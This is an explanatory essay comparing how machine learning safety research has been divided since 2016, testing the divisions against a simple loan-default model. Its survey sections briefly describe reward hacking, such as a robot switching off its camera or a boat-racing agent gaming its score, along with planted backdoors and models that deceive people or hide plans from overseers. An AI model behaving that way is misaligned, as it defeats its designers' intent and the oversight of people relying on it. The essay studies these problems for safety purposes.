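# How machine learning safety research is divided, and whether the division fits simple models

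## What a machine learning model is, and what makes one simple

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule, called a model, from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Spam filters and chatbots such as ChatGPT are both made this way. Machine learning safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from systems that learn from data, though researchers disagree about how much it covers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), for instance, puts the "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", where "long-tail" refers to rare and extreme events.

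Researchers divided machine learning safety into areas largely with big neural networks in mind, but a useful learned model can consist of just four numbers. Whether the areas fit such a model depends on what a model is and what people mean by calling one simple.

### Fitting a model

Take an imaginary lender that wants to know how likely an applicant is to default, that is, to fail to repay. The lender has records of past borrowers. Each record holds some inputs, which statisticians call features, and the outcome. Suppose there are three features: $x_1$ is the number of payments the person missed in the past year, $x_2$ is the person's debts as a share of yearly income, and $x_3$ is the number of years in the current job. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, combines them like this:

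$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sum $z$ can be any number. The second formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so that $p$ can serve as a probability of default. The model's only parameters are the weights $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and the constant $b$.

Suppose fitting produced $b=-3$, $w_1=0.9$, $w_2=2.5$ and $w_3=-0.1$. An applicant has missed two payments, owes 40% of a year's income and has held the same job for four years. Then $z = -3 + 1.8 + 1.0 - 0.4 = -0.6$, and $p = 1/(1+e^{0.6})$, or about 0.354. A third missed payment would raise $z$ to 0.3 and $p$ to about 0.574, and anyone can check both estimates with a calculator.

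The parameters come from the training data, here the past borrowers, so no programmer has to specify that missed payments make default more likely. Training uses a loss, which is a formula that scores how bad a prediction was. Logistic regression normally uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If the applicant above defaults, the loss is $-\ln 0.354$, about 1.04. If the applicant repays, it is about 0.44. The loss is much larger for confident mistakes, such as 4.6 for a default that the model had put at 1%. Training repeatedly adjusts the four parameters in whatever direction lowers the average loss over all the past borrowers.

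What the lender cares about, of course, is the next applicant. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, define the generalisation error of a model $h$ as

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)\neq y]$$

$R(h)$ is the probability that the model's verdict $h(x)$ differs from the true outcome $y$ for a case drawn at random from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that produces the cases. (For the lender, the verdict could be "default" whenever $p$ exceeds one half.) Developers usually do not know $\mathcal{D}$, so they cannot compute $R(h)$. They estimate it by keeping some records out of the training, running the model on them and counting the mistakes. For example, 120 mistakes in 1,000 held-back records give an estimate of 12%. The estimate assumes that future applicants come from the same distribution as the records, and a recession would be enough to make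 that assumption false.

### From a decision tree to an agent

A decision tree is a flow chart that a computer builds from data. The lender's tree might first separate applicants with two or more missed payments from everyone else, then split that group by whether they owe more than 35% of their income. Every path ends in a leaf, which stores the share of past borrowers there who defaulted. The applicant above would land in the leaf for people with several missed payments and high debts, where perhaps 45 in 100 defaulted. To build the tree, the fitting program tries many features and cut-off points at each branch and keeps the split that best separates defaulters from the rest. *What is AI?*, an explainer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a decision tree as symbolic rules "in the form of a tree of logical conditions".

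A model can combine many decision trees. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different random sample of the records, and the forest averages their answers. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Such ensembles often predict better than any one tree, but they are very large for flow charts. A tree with ten levels of branching can contain 1,023 tests, so a thousand such trees can contain more than a million, and a single prediction may require ten thousand tests.

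A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit does roughly what the logistic regression does: it takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model whose first layers pick up edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The model learns these intermediate features in training, without an engineer specifying them. Even a modest network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs, one middle layer of 100 units and 10 outputs, has 79,510 parameters.

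Large language models are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text. The first stage of training uses essentially the same loss as the lender's model, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what really happened, which here is the next word or fragment of a word. Later stages adjust the model further, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The big practical difference from the lender's model is that nobody fixes the question in advance. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the model uses the same parameters to produce a translation, a legal summary or a piece of code.

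An agent is such a model surrounded by software, called scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding supplies tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model produces a step, the software carries it out, and the result becomes new input to the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Manus AI, an agent that can search the web, develop software and make purchases online, whereas the lender's model can only output a number.

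### Three meanings of "simple"

A model can be simple in three ways: it can be small, readable or narrow. A small model has few parameters, and a readable one lets a person follow how it gets from input to output. Bengio and colleagues call an AI model narrow if its designers made it for one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The lender's logistic regression is simple in all three ways, but other models may be simple in only one or two.

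A model's size can be counted, but its readability is harder to define. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls a model simulatable if a person can think through it as a whole. Even a list of plain if-then rules fails this standard if it is long enough, while a neural network with a single unit passes. The same work calls a model decomposable, a weaker standard, if each input, parameter and calculation can be explained by itself. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, the decision trees count as simulatable because the researchers capped their depth. The linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the lender's does, count as decomposable because the sign and size of each weight indicate what that input contributes.

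Even a linear model can lose both properties. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), people cannot simulate a linear model that has very many inputs, and cannot meaningfully take one apart when its inputs are heavily engineered. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports a convention that classes decision trees and linear regression as transparent, and random forests and deep learning as opaque. That convention is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb about typical models. How much a person can foresee from even a short formula is disputed.

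| Model | Few parameters? | Can a person follow it? | Narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, three features | Yes, four | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree, three levels deep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear spam filter, one weight per word | No | One weight at a time | Yes |
| Forest of a thousand deep trees | No | No | Yes |
| Network that reads digits | By current standards | No | Yes |
| Small language model | Only beside larger ones | No | No |

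The forest and the small language model are each simple in one way but not in another. A lender could replace its four numbers with a forest containing a million tests, which nobody could read but which would still only estimate defaults. Developers may call a language model small because it runs on a laptop, but it can still write an email or answer a medical question. Distillation makes small models more capable by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger and usually larger "teacher", so that the student gains much of the teacher's ability with fewer parameters.

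Narrowness matters for safety in its own right. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the limits of early models were often trivial to know, since a model trained on images of handwritten digits can do little besides classify such images. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3, by contrast, turned out to be able to do arithmetic, which no one had explicitly trained them to do. The digit reader's scope is so narrow that making its 79,510 parameters legible would add little to what people already know about what it can do.

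### Harm, and the system around the model

An estimate of 35% can cause harm only when somebody acts on it, and for that the model has to be part of a larger system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model, at least in today's neural networks, consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the structure into which the parameters fit), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. By analogy, the lender's model is a formula and four numbers, and the lender's system also includes the application form, the database of debts and the cut-off above which the software rejects applicants.

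The boundary between a model and an AI system is not clear-cut. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms and 43 of models, many of which define a model only by its relation to a system. Courts and regulators have still had to distinguish the two. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because it held that components they had built around the model elicited the behaviour. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, which changed the system but may well have left any personal data absorbed by the model in place.

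Engineers distinguish hazards from accidents when they describe how such arrangements go wrong. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of slides on a method for analysing hazards, defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, such as injury, property damage or pollution. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. If the lender's database stops recording repayments, that is a hazard. The accident happens when a family that has paid off its debts applies for a mortgage, no clerk looks at the file, and the family loses the house. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event in which one could. The harms it lists include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations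 of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Thomas's definition of a hazard suits learned models better, because a stale database is a lasting condition and may not cause an event that anyone notices for months.

A loss can occur even when every component works as designed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) lists interactions among such components as an increasingly common and important cause. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose risk is above 20%, and its new web form enters zero years in the current job for self-employed people, as its specification requires. An applicant with one missed payment, debts of 40% and ten years of self-employment should get $z=-2.1$, a risk of 11%. The form's zero raises $z$ to $-1.1$ and the risk to 25%, so the software turns the applicant down. The arithmetic is right, and the form, the model and the cut-off all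 do what their designers intended.

For this reason, Mohseni and colleagues use the word "safety" only for systems. They judge a model only by whether it is dependable, meaning that it keeps its prediction errors low. Much of the machine learning literature uses "safety" more loosely and applies it to models too.

### The question

Hendrycks and colleagues divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They argue that it is needed partly because deep learning models have "inscrutable weights", are hard to break into modules, and show capabilities that no one planned. The lender's formula has none of these features. Mohseni and colleagues also concentrate on deep networks, but mention in passing that formally verifying shallow and linear models on a few sensor readings avoids the difficulties that images bring. The self-employed applicant still lost the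 loan, even though the formula was simple. The OECD holds that simple systems still carry risk and need assurance, although the assurance may be easier to provide.

Do the failures of simple models fit a division of safety research made largely with deep learning in mind, and is it useful to classify them that way? The two questions can have different answers. The stale database is easy to file under robustness or monitoring, but the label may not help anyone find the fault sooner. An answer that holds for the four-number formula, which is small, readable and narrow, also need not hold for the forest or for the language model on a laptop.

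## How safety research has been divided since 2016

Each division of safety research rests on a principle, such as where a fault arises or at what stage of the work someone can catch it. For simple models, the principle matters more than the examples, because a definition written with robots or chatbots in mind can still cover a four-number formula.

### Faults in the design process

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems about accidents. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left it out of their list.

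"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts five problems by "where in the process things went wrong", and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Two of the problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective function, the formula that training pushes a system to maximise. The system would then cause harm even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data. Negative side effects occur when the objective leaves out things that matter, so that a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. Reward hacking occurs when the objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for finding no mess could switch off its own camera.

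The designer may instead be able to tell good behaviour from bad, but only through checks that take too much time or money to make often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put lost phones aside. It could ask people whether an object is theirs, but it can't ask all day, so it has to behave well with only a few answers. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight.

The remaining two problems arise when the objective is right but the learning goes wrong, because there is too little data, the data are poorly chosen, or the model cannot represent the right rule. Safe exploration means that a robot trying out mopping strategies should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means that a robot should detect when its surroundings differ from those it trained in and still behave sensibly, because habits learned in an office may be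 dangerous on a factory floor.

This sorting is useful because the faults need different remedies. More data may well help the robot on the factory floor, but it will only make a robot with the wrong objective better at pursuing that objective.

The proposals for limiting side effects show the kind of research that such a label leads to. A designer could subtract a penalty $d(s_i, s_0)$ from the robot's reward, where $s_0$ is the state of the room at the start, $s_i$ is its state now, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. But the robot would then lose reward for changes that people make too, so it might push a chair back whenever somebody moved it. It would be better to compare the room with the state it would have reached if the robot had stayed passive. The designer must then define "passive", which is hard when the robot is holding a heavy box and letting go would do damage. The designer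 must also choose $d$ carefully, because a spinning fan can count as either a constant environment or one that never stops changing, depending on how the designer describes the room.

Amodei and colleagues considered supervised learning systems, which learn from examples with known answers, as the lender's model does, and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by acting and receiving rewards. They acknowledged that some of their problems make sense only for reinforcement learning. They expected safety problems to become more pressing as agents and their environments grew more complex and as systems acted more autonomously, but accepted that such problems can exist without these trends. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people have relatively little potential for harm. Their definitions of the five problems do not require a system to be large, general or based on deep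 learning. They traced accidents to a designer's objective or to the learning process, an assumption that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticised as too narrow for real deployments.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grouped the problems into fewer, broader areas. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents. The environments cover most of the 2016 problems and some new ones, such as whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. Each environment has a reward function, whose output the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. If the two functions differ, the environment poses a specification problem, since an agent could maximise its reward and still do the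 wrong thing. If they are the same and the agent still performs badly, the problem is robustness. The paper thus used a comparison of two functions to express the distinction that Amodei and colleagues had made between a wrong objective and faulty learning.

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind added assurance in a blog post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*. Their scheme divides the work into three parts. Specification means defining the purpose of a system, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it once it is running, which includes being able to look inside it and stop it.

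Ortega and Maini split specification further into three kinds. The ideal specification is what people want, the design specification is what the developers build into the system, and the revealed specification is the description that best fits how the system behaves. For the lender, the ideal might be to refuse only people who would fail to repay. The design specification is the average loss over past borrowers. The revealed specification includes refusing a self-employed applicant whose ten years of work the web form recorded as zero. A specification problem is a gap between the ideal and revealed specifications. Comparing each with the design specification shows whether the developers asked for the wrong thing or failed to get what they asked for.

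*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs for policymakers begun in 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has the same three areas. According to the overview, robustness guarantees that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, specification is about whether its behaviour matches the designer's intentions, and assurance is about establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand it. This definition of assurance is narrower than DeepMind's, which also includes the means of intervening, and CSET's brief on assurance is about interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs.

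The overview contrasts "modern" machine learning with control theory, whose methods let engineers guarantee that an aircraft component will almost never fail. This suggests that CSET had complex learned systems in mind, but the definitions use the word "system" and set no threshold. In the brief on specification, CSET exempts "the simplest settings" from its claim that desired behaviour is hard to convey, but a simple setting can involve a complex model. Its example of a task that is fairly easy to specify is choosing the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light, which is easy to describe even if a large neural network does it.

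In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, another CSET brief, Toner and Acharya (2022) credit DeepMind's post as one source of their three areas. They kept robustness, replaced assurance with interpretability, and replaced specification with reward learning, which covers methods for a system to learn what its objective should be. They then looked for these areas in a map of published research that groups papers into clusters by their citations. After a keyword search and several rounds of manual screening, they had eight clusters containing 15,197 papers. The three robustness clusters held 6,154 of them. By far the largest of these three held 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong.

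Toner and Acharya raise the possibility that researchers had concentrated on one kind of attack and neglected the rest of robustness, but their choice of search terms probably explains part of the result. They searched for "adversarial example" but not "distributional shift", which they left out because researchers use it in so many branches of machine learning. Their search was therefore less likely to find work on distribution shift.

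Their definition of interpretability does mention size, since the aim is to turn "the millions or billions of parameters in a machine learning model" into something people can understand. Read literally, that excludes the lender's four-parameter model, although the wish to know why a model refused someone is the same at any size.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The four-area division of 2021 has a different principle, which Hendrycks and colleagues explain in a footnote to their appendix. They treat risk as a product:

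$$\text{risk} = \text{prevalence of the hazard} \times \text{exposure to it} \times \text{damage it does}$$

Their example is a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor makes the hazard rarer, a warning sign reduces the number of people who walk across it, and young adults suffer less from a fall than the elderly do. Suppose a lobby is wet on 10 days a year, 200 people cross it on each of those days, and one crossing in 1,000 ends in an injury, for a total of two injuries a year. Halving any one of these factors prevents one injury a year, and halving all three reduces the rate to one injury every four years.

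In these terms, robustness makes a system less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring reduces exposure to them, alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, and systemic safety reduces hazards in its surroundings. In the example, the fan stands for systemic safety, the sign for monitoring and the young adults for robustness. Alignment has no counterpart because a floor has no objective that could be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues see the four areas as layers of protection, each of which may stop what another lets through, and divide the areas into twelve problems.

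Hendrycks and colleagues define robustness as creating models that are "resilient to adversaries, unusual situations, and Black Swan events". They divide it into two problems. The first is surviving black swans, which are rare and extreme events outside anyone's previous experience. Ordinary data may not be enough to prepare a model for unusual situations. A stop sign, for example, can be tilted, hidden behind a branch or printed on a shirt, and a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Another example is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and to each other, and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The second problem is adversarial robustness. Researchers often study it by allowing an attacker only tiny changes to an image, but Hendrycks and colleagues want them to study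 broader attacks too, since someone writing a malicious program does not need it to resemble any particular harmless one.

Monitoring covers three problems. Anomaly detection means noticing unusual inputs or uses, including deliberate misuse, and warning an operator without raising so many false alarms that the operator starts ignoring them. Representative outputs give people an accurate impression of what the model knows. For a model that produces probabilities, this means calibration, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which the model forecasts a 70% chance of rain. For a model that produces text, it means honesty. Hidden functionality includes abilities that emerge without anyone planning them, and backdoors, which are responses that an attacker has planted during training. A face recognition system with a backdoor might work normally except that it lets anyone wearing a certain piece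 of jewellery into the building.

Alignment means building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". It contains five problems:

- Value learning looks for better measures of what people care about than clicks or hours of viewing.
- Translating values into action is hard because a system may break its objective into smaller goals, which can then take over from the main one.
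- Proxy gaming is close to the reward hacking of 2016. In one boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats, without finishing the race.
- Value clarification deals with the possibility that people's considered values will change and leave an old objective out of date.
- Unintended consequences are outcomes that neither the people who set the objective nor the system was aiming for.

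Hendrycks and colleagues list only two problems under systemic safety, cybersecurity and better decisions by institutions, though they say the list is incomplete. They define this research as applying machine learning to hazards in a system's surroundings, such as by finding holes in the software around it or making forecasts for political leaders. They call policy and governance work integral to safe deployment, but they were writing for technical researchers. A rule that a clerk must read every refused loan application would make lending safer, but it would not count as systemic safety research under their definition.

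The short definitions of the four areas do not mention size or deep learning, and the trading systems in the Flash Crash example need not have been large neural networks. The paper is nonetheless written with large and increasingly capable models in mind. It concentrates on "cases where greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety", and it introduces alignment by contrasting most technologies, which are simply tools, with future systems that may be more like agents. Size is also part of the definition of emergence, one of the hazards that the areas are meant to reduce. Emergence appears as a system grows or as its parts come together, and is absent from smaller versions of the same system. A small model may therefore belong in the monitoring area but lack one of the hazards that monitoring is meant to find.

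### Gaps in engineering standards

Mohseni and colleagues started from the safety standards that engineers use for software in cars and industrial equipment. Many of these standards assume that a person wrote the code and can trace each part of it to a requirement. According to a review they cite, about 40% of automotive software safety methods do not apply to learned models. They identified five gaps in how the standards apply to machine learning, and sorted about 300 papers into three strategies for closing them.

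Inherently safe design is meant to address the difficulties of specifying, inspecting and verifying a model by producing models that are free of errors in their intended domain, or that can be proved to be. The lender only has to check that $w_1 = 0.9$ is positive to prove that another missed payment always raises the estimated risk, whatever the applicant's other details are. This is far from proving that the model is free of errors, since its estimates could still be wrong. For a deep network, even checking properties of this kind can require an infeasible amount of computation.

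Enhancing performance and robustness, which Mohseni and colleagues think is the strategy practitioners use most, aims to make errors rarer rather than eliminate them. It includes better training methods, better network structures and more varied data. Run-time error detection is meant to catch the remaining errors before they cause the whole system to fail. It includes estimates of the model's uncertainty and detectors for outliers and attacks. Mohseni and colleagues therefore group techniques by the kind of protection they provide, whichever fault made it necessary.

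Mohseni and colleagues also define the errors that these strategies are supposed to reduce. Besides the generalisation error, which a model makes on new cases from the distribution it trained on, they distinguish adversarial error, which an attacker causes by altering the input, and distributional error. The last is the increase in error when the cases in use come from a different distribution than the training data, or

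$$p_S(x,y) \neq p_T(x,y)$$

Here $S$ stands for the source of the training data, $T$ for the target setting in which people use the model, $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the outcome. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same ($p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ while $p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x)$). The lender would see this if it opened a branch in a town where people carry more debt, as long as people with the same records were equally likely to default in both places. In label shift, the outcomes become more or less common but the mix of inputs for each outcome stays the same ($p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ while $p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y)$). Mohseni and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recognise pneumonia on summer X-rays and then used in winter, when more patients have the disease. A recession could make default more common and also change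 the typical records of people who default, which would fit neither definition but would still be a distribution shift in the general sense.

This mathematics and the definitions of the strategies do not depend on the size of the model, but the techniques in the survey are mostly for deep networks. Smaller models appear mainly as a contrast.

### Stages of work and sources of harm

More recent divisions cover fewer kinds of models but more kinds of harm. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from an April 2025 conference, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on a draft. It draws on the first International AI Safety Report and earlier research agendas, and groups technical research by what people do before, during and after building a system.

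Risk assessment aims to establish how severe and how likely a potential harm is. It includes audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and metrology (the science of measurement). Developers and regulators can base decisions on the results. For example, if a system gives substantial help with cyberattacks in a test, they may treat the risk as unacceptable.

As is usual in safety engineering, developers specify what the system should do, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. Song and colleagues distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The lender's web form would pass verification, because it entered zero for self-employed people as its specification required, but somebody should have noticed during validation that the specification was bad.

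Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. Song and colleagues extend it to the wider set of AI systems in use and to society's ability to adapt, including its economy and security. This makes it broader than DeepMind's category of assurance, which concerns a single system. The Singapore document also uses the word "assurance", but for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended.

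Song and colleagues state which systems they intend to cover. They define an AI model broadly, as a computer program, often the product of learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. The lender's formula easily meets that definition. But they use "AI systems" to mean general-purpose systems, which can perform a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do so, and this excludes the lender's formula. Because they limit the scope by generality and set no minimum number of parameters, a small language model could be in scope while a forest of a thousand large decision trees is not.

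*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides risks by the source of harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user deliberately gets a system to do harm that its developer did not want. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm against the developer's intentions. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs repair. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

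The four definitions thus differ in who, if anyone, meant harm and who knew about it. Shah and colleagues focus mostly on misuse and misalignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that match highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. The definitions don't mention parameters or deep learning, but a system can be misaligned in this sense only if it can know something about the consequences of what it does.

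The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also covers only general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation and attacks with the help of AI. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to a loss of human control over a system. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, come from widespread use and can arise even if each system works well. Hendrycks and colleagues used "systemic" differently, to mean the conditions around a machine learning system that make it more likely to fail. Bengio and colleagues cover risk management separately, so they classify responses to risks apart from the sources of those risks.

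### Why the principle changed

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's computers, and it complies. Amodei and colleagues would treat this as a security matter, outside their list of accidents. It is also hard to say where the design process failed, because the developer did not choose the task and the model carried it out competently. Shah and colleagues can simply call it misuse. Song and colleagues can examine it stage by stage, asking whether tests revealed the ability before release, whether training taught the model to refuse, and whether anyone was watching for such requests afterwards.

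General-purpose models probably explain much of the change. Sorting by technical fault works best when a designer has one task in mind and can compare the result with it. When millions of users set the tasks, harm may come from a user's intentions, from the model or from the combined effect of many users, and knowing which becomes important. Research on capable models also attracted readers who must make decisions about them. Song and colleagues point out that regulations and company commitments already require developers to assess risks before they deploy a system. Regulators can use a division by stage, unlike a list of technical faults, to see when to act.

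The newer divisions are less helpful for diagnosis. If the lender's estimates go wrong in a recession, the problem fits distributional shift on the 2016 list, which suggests collecting fresh data or finding a way to detect the change. "Malfunction" and "mistake" would also be correct, but they would apply equally if the lender had mistyped one of the weights. The lender might discover the problem at a stage such as control, which may be far from the stage where it began.

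The newer divisions differ from the older ones less than their labels suggest. Mohseni and colleagues already separated design from run time in their 2021 strategies, and the Singapore document includes specification and verification in its development stage. Robustness and alignment remain research topics under all of the newer headings. The range of models covered has changed more clearly. The older definitions mostly include simple models, although they were written with something else in mind, while the Singapore and 2026 documents exclude narrow models in their statements of scope. That exclusion reflects a choice about where to direct effort, and much of the work under their headings, such as checking a system against its specification, would make sense for a decision tree.

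The table below compares the divisions. Its last column covers the areas' definitions and any statement of scope that applies to them.

| Division | Principle | Areas | Systems in view | Is there a limit on size, generality or deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Where the design process went wrong | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, distributional shift | Reinforcement learning agents and supervised systems | No |
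| DeepMind, 2018 | The job to do: define the purpose, withstand disturbance, monitor and control | Specification, robustness, assurance | AI systems, especially learning agents | No |
| CSET, 2021 | The same three areas, with assurance closer to understanding | Robustness, assurance, specification | Modern machine learning systems | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Which factor of risk the research reduces | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Large and increasingly capable models | Not for the areas; size defines one hazard, emergence |
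| Mohseni and colleagues, 2021 | The kind of protection, taken from engineering practice | Inherently safe design, performance and robustness, run-time error detection | Mainly deep networks | No |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Stage of work | Risk assessment, development, control | General-purpose AI, including agents | Yes, generality |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Source of harm | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Artificial general intelligence | Yes, generality and a high level of skill |
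| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Source of harm | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | General-purpose AI | Yes, generality |

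## Where the areas overlap and how their borders have moved

Hendrycks and colleagues posted five versions of their paper between 28 September 2021 and 16 June 2022, and changed how they described two of the four areas. The fourth area was called "External Safety" in an earlier version and "Systemic Safety" in the abstract listed with the fifth. Their description of alignment also changed, from "steering ML systems" to "reducing inherent model hazards". The submission history does not list the edits, so it shows only that both changes had been made by 16 June 2022.

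The new terms probably come from safety engineering. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines an inherent hazard as one that is characteristic of a system, like the dangerous materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the wider arrangement of people and technology, including management and attitudes to safety. The change matters for simple models. It is hard to see what anyone would steer in a four-number formula, but it makes sense to ask whether the formula is itself a source of danger.

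The renamed fourth area kept its two problems, cybersecurity and better decisions by institutions. Hendrycks had expected it to grow, and suggested auditing tools and machine learning that helps people cooperate as possible additions. The website of ML Safety, a research community concerned with advanced AI, later listed "Cooperative AI" in this area. A copy of the home page for *Introduction to ML Safety*, an online course, calls the third area, alignment, "Control" and describes it as reducing inherent hazards. In the 2025 Singapore document, however, "control" means watching a finished system and intervening, which is closer to monitoring.

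### Where honesty belongs

Honesty has moved from monitoring to alignment. The 2021 paper places it under monitoring, next to calibration, because both give people an accurate impression of what a model knows. Hendrycks and Mazeika list dishonesty among the hazards that alignment should reduce. The ML Safety site also places honesty under alignment, but leaves calibration in monitoring under the name "interpretable uncertainty".

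Hendrycks and a co-author explain their reasons in a post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They define an honest model as one that outputs only what it believes. A model able to deceive people could hide its plans until nobody could stop it, so the danger comes from the model itself. They prefer honesty to truthfulness as a research goal because work on truthfulness usually combines honesty with calibration and accuracy, and better accuracy makes a model generally more capable. Yet they also argue that honest models would give human monitors a more accurate impression of what the models believe, which is essentially the reason for the original placement.

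Research on lying by models can reasonably be classed as either alignment or monitoring. Lying is a tendency of the model, but it also makes the information that reaches the operator less reliable. A researcher looking for lies may have to compare a model's internal representations with its outputs, which is monitoring work even if the aim is alignment.

### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika connect the areas to an equation, a revised form of the product in the 2021 footnote:

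$$\text{Risk} = \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Hazard}$$

The factors are similar to those of 2021, but hazard now covers severity as well as prevalence, and vulnerability replaces the damage done. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact, so it is not a formula for calculating risk.

As in 2021, robustness corresponds to vulnerability, monitoring to exposure, and alignment to the hazards inherent in a model. Systemic safety now has a larger role because it can reduce all three factors, so its overlap with the other areas is part of the scheme.

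An extended version of the equation divides the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would then have no limit. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not assign this ability to any area. For the lender's applicants, it could mean an appeal that reverses a wrongful mortgage refusal before the family loses the house.

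The match between monitoring and exposure is the weakest of the three. *Summary of ML Safety Course* illustrates the factors with flu: the hazard is how widespread and severe the disease is, exposure is how often someone meets likely carriers, and old age or poor health increases vulnerability. If a test identifies the carriers, exposure falls if other people avoid them, but the hazard falls instead if doctors treat them. The test only provides information, and which factor changes depends on how people use it.

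An engineer from the oil and gas industry raised a similar difficulty in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review of lectures that Hendrycks created. The engineer, who had not worked in machine learning, found the four concepts "rather fuzzy" and struggled to see why each belonged with its factor in the course's risk equation. For example, an alarm that detects a wet floor may lead people to walk around the water, or it may prompt someone to remove the hazard by mopping it up, but it does not soften a fall. The reviewer preferred to define risk as the probability of an event times the severity of its consequences, since this separates measures that prevent an accident from measures that limit the damage. The reviewer conceded that the course's equation implicitly contains the same distinction, since hazard and exposure relate to causes and vulnerability relates to effects.

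In a reply included in the review, Thomas Woodside, who helped to make the course, pointed out that anomaly detection could also recognise situations where an AI system would be dangerous to use, and stop people from using it there. This kind of monitoring reduces exposure, but Hendrycks and Mazeika write that anomaly detection can also trigger a fail-safe, which limits the damage when a system fails. The equation is therefore more convincing as a description of what each area mainly does than as a way of separating them.

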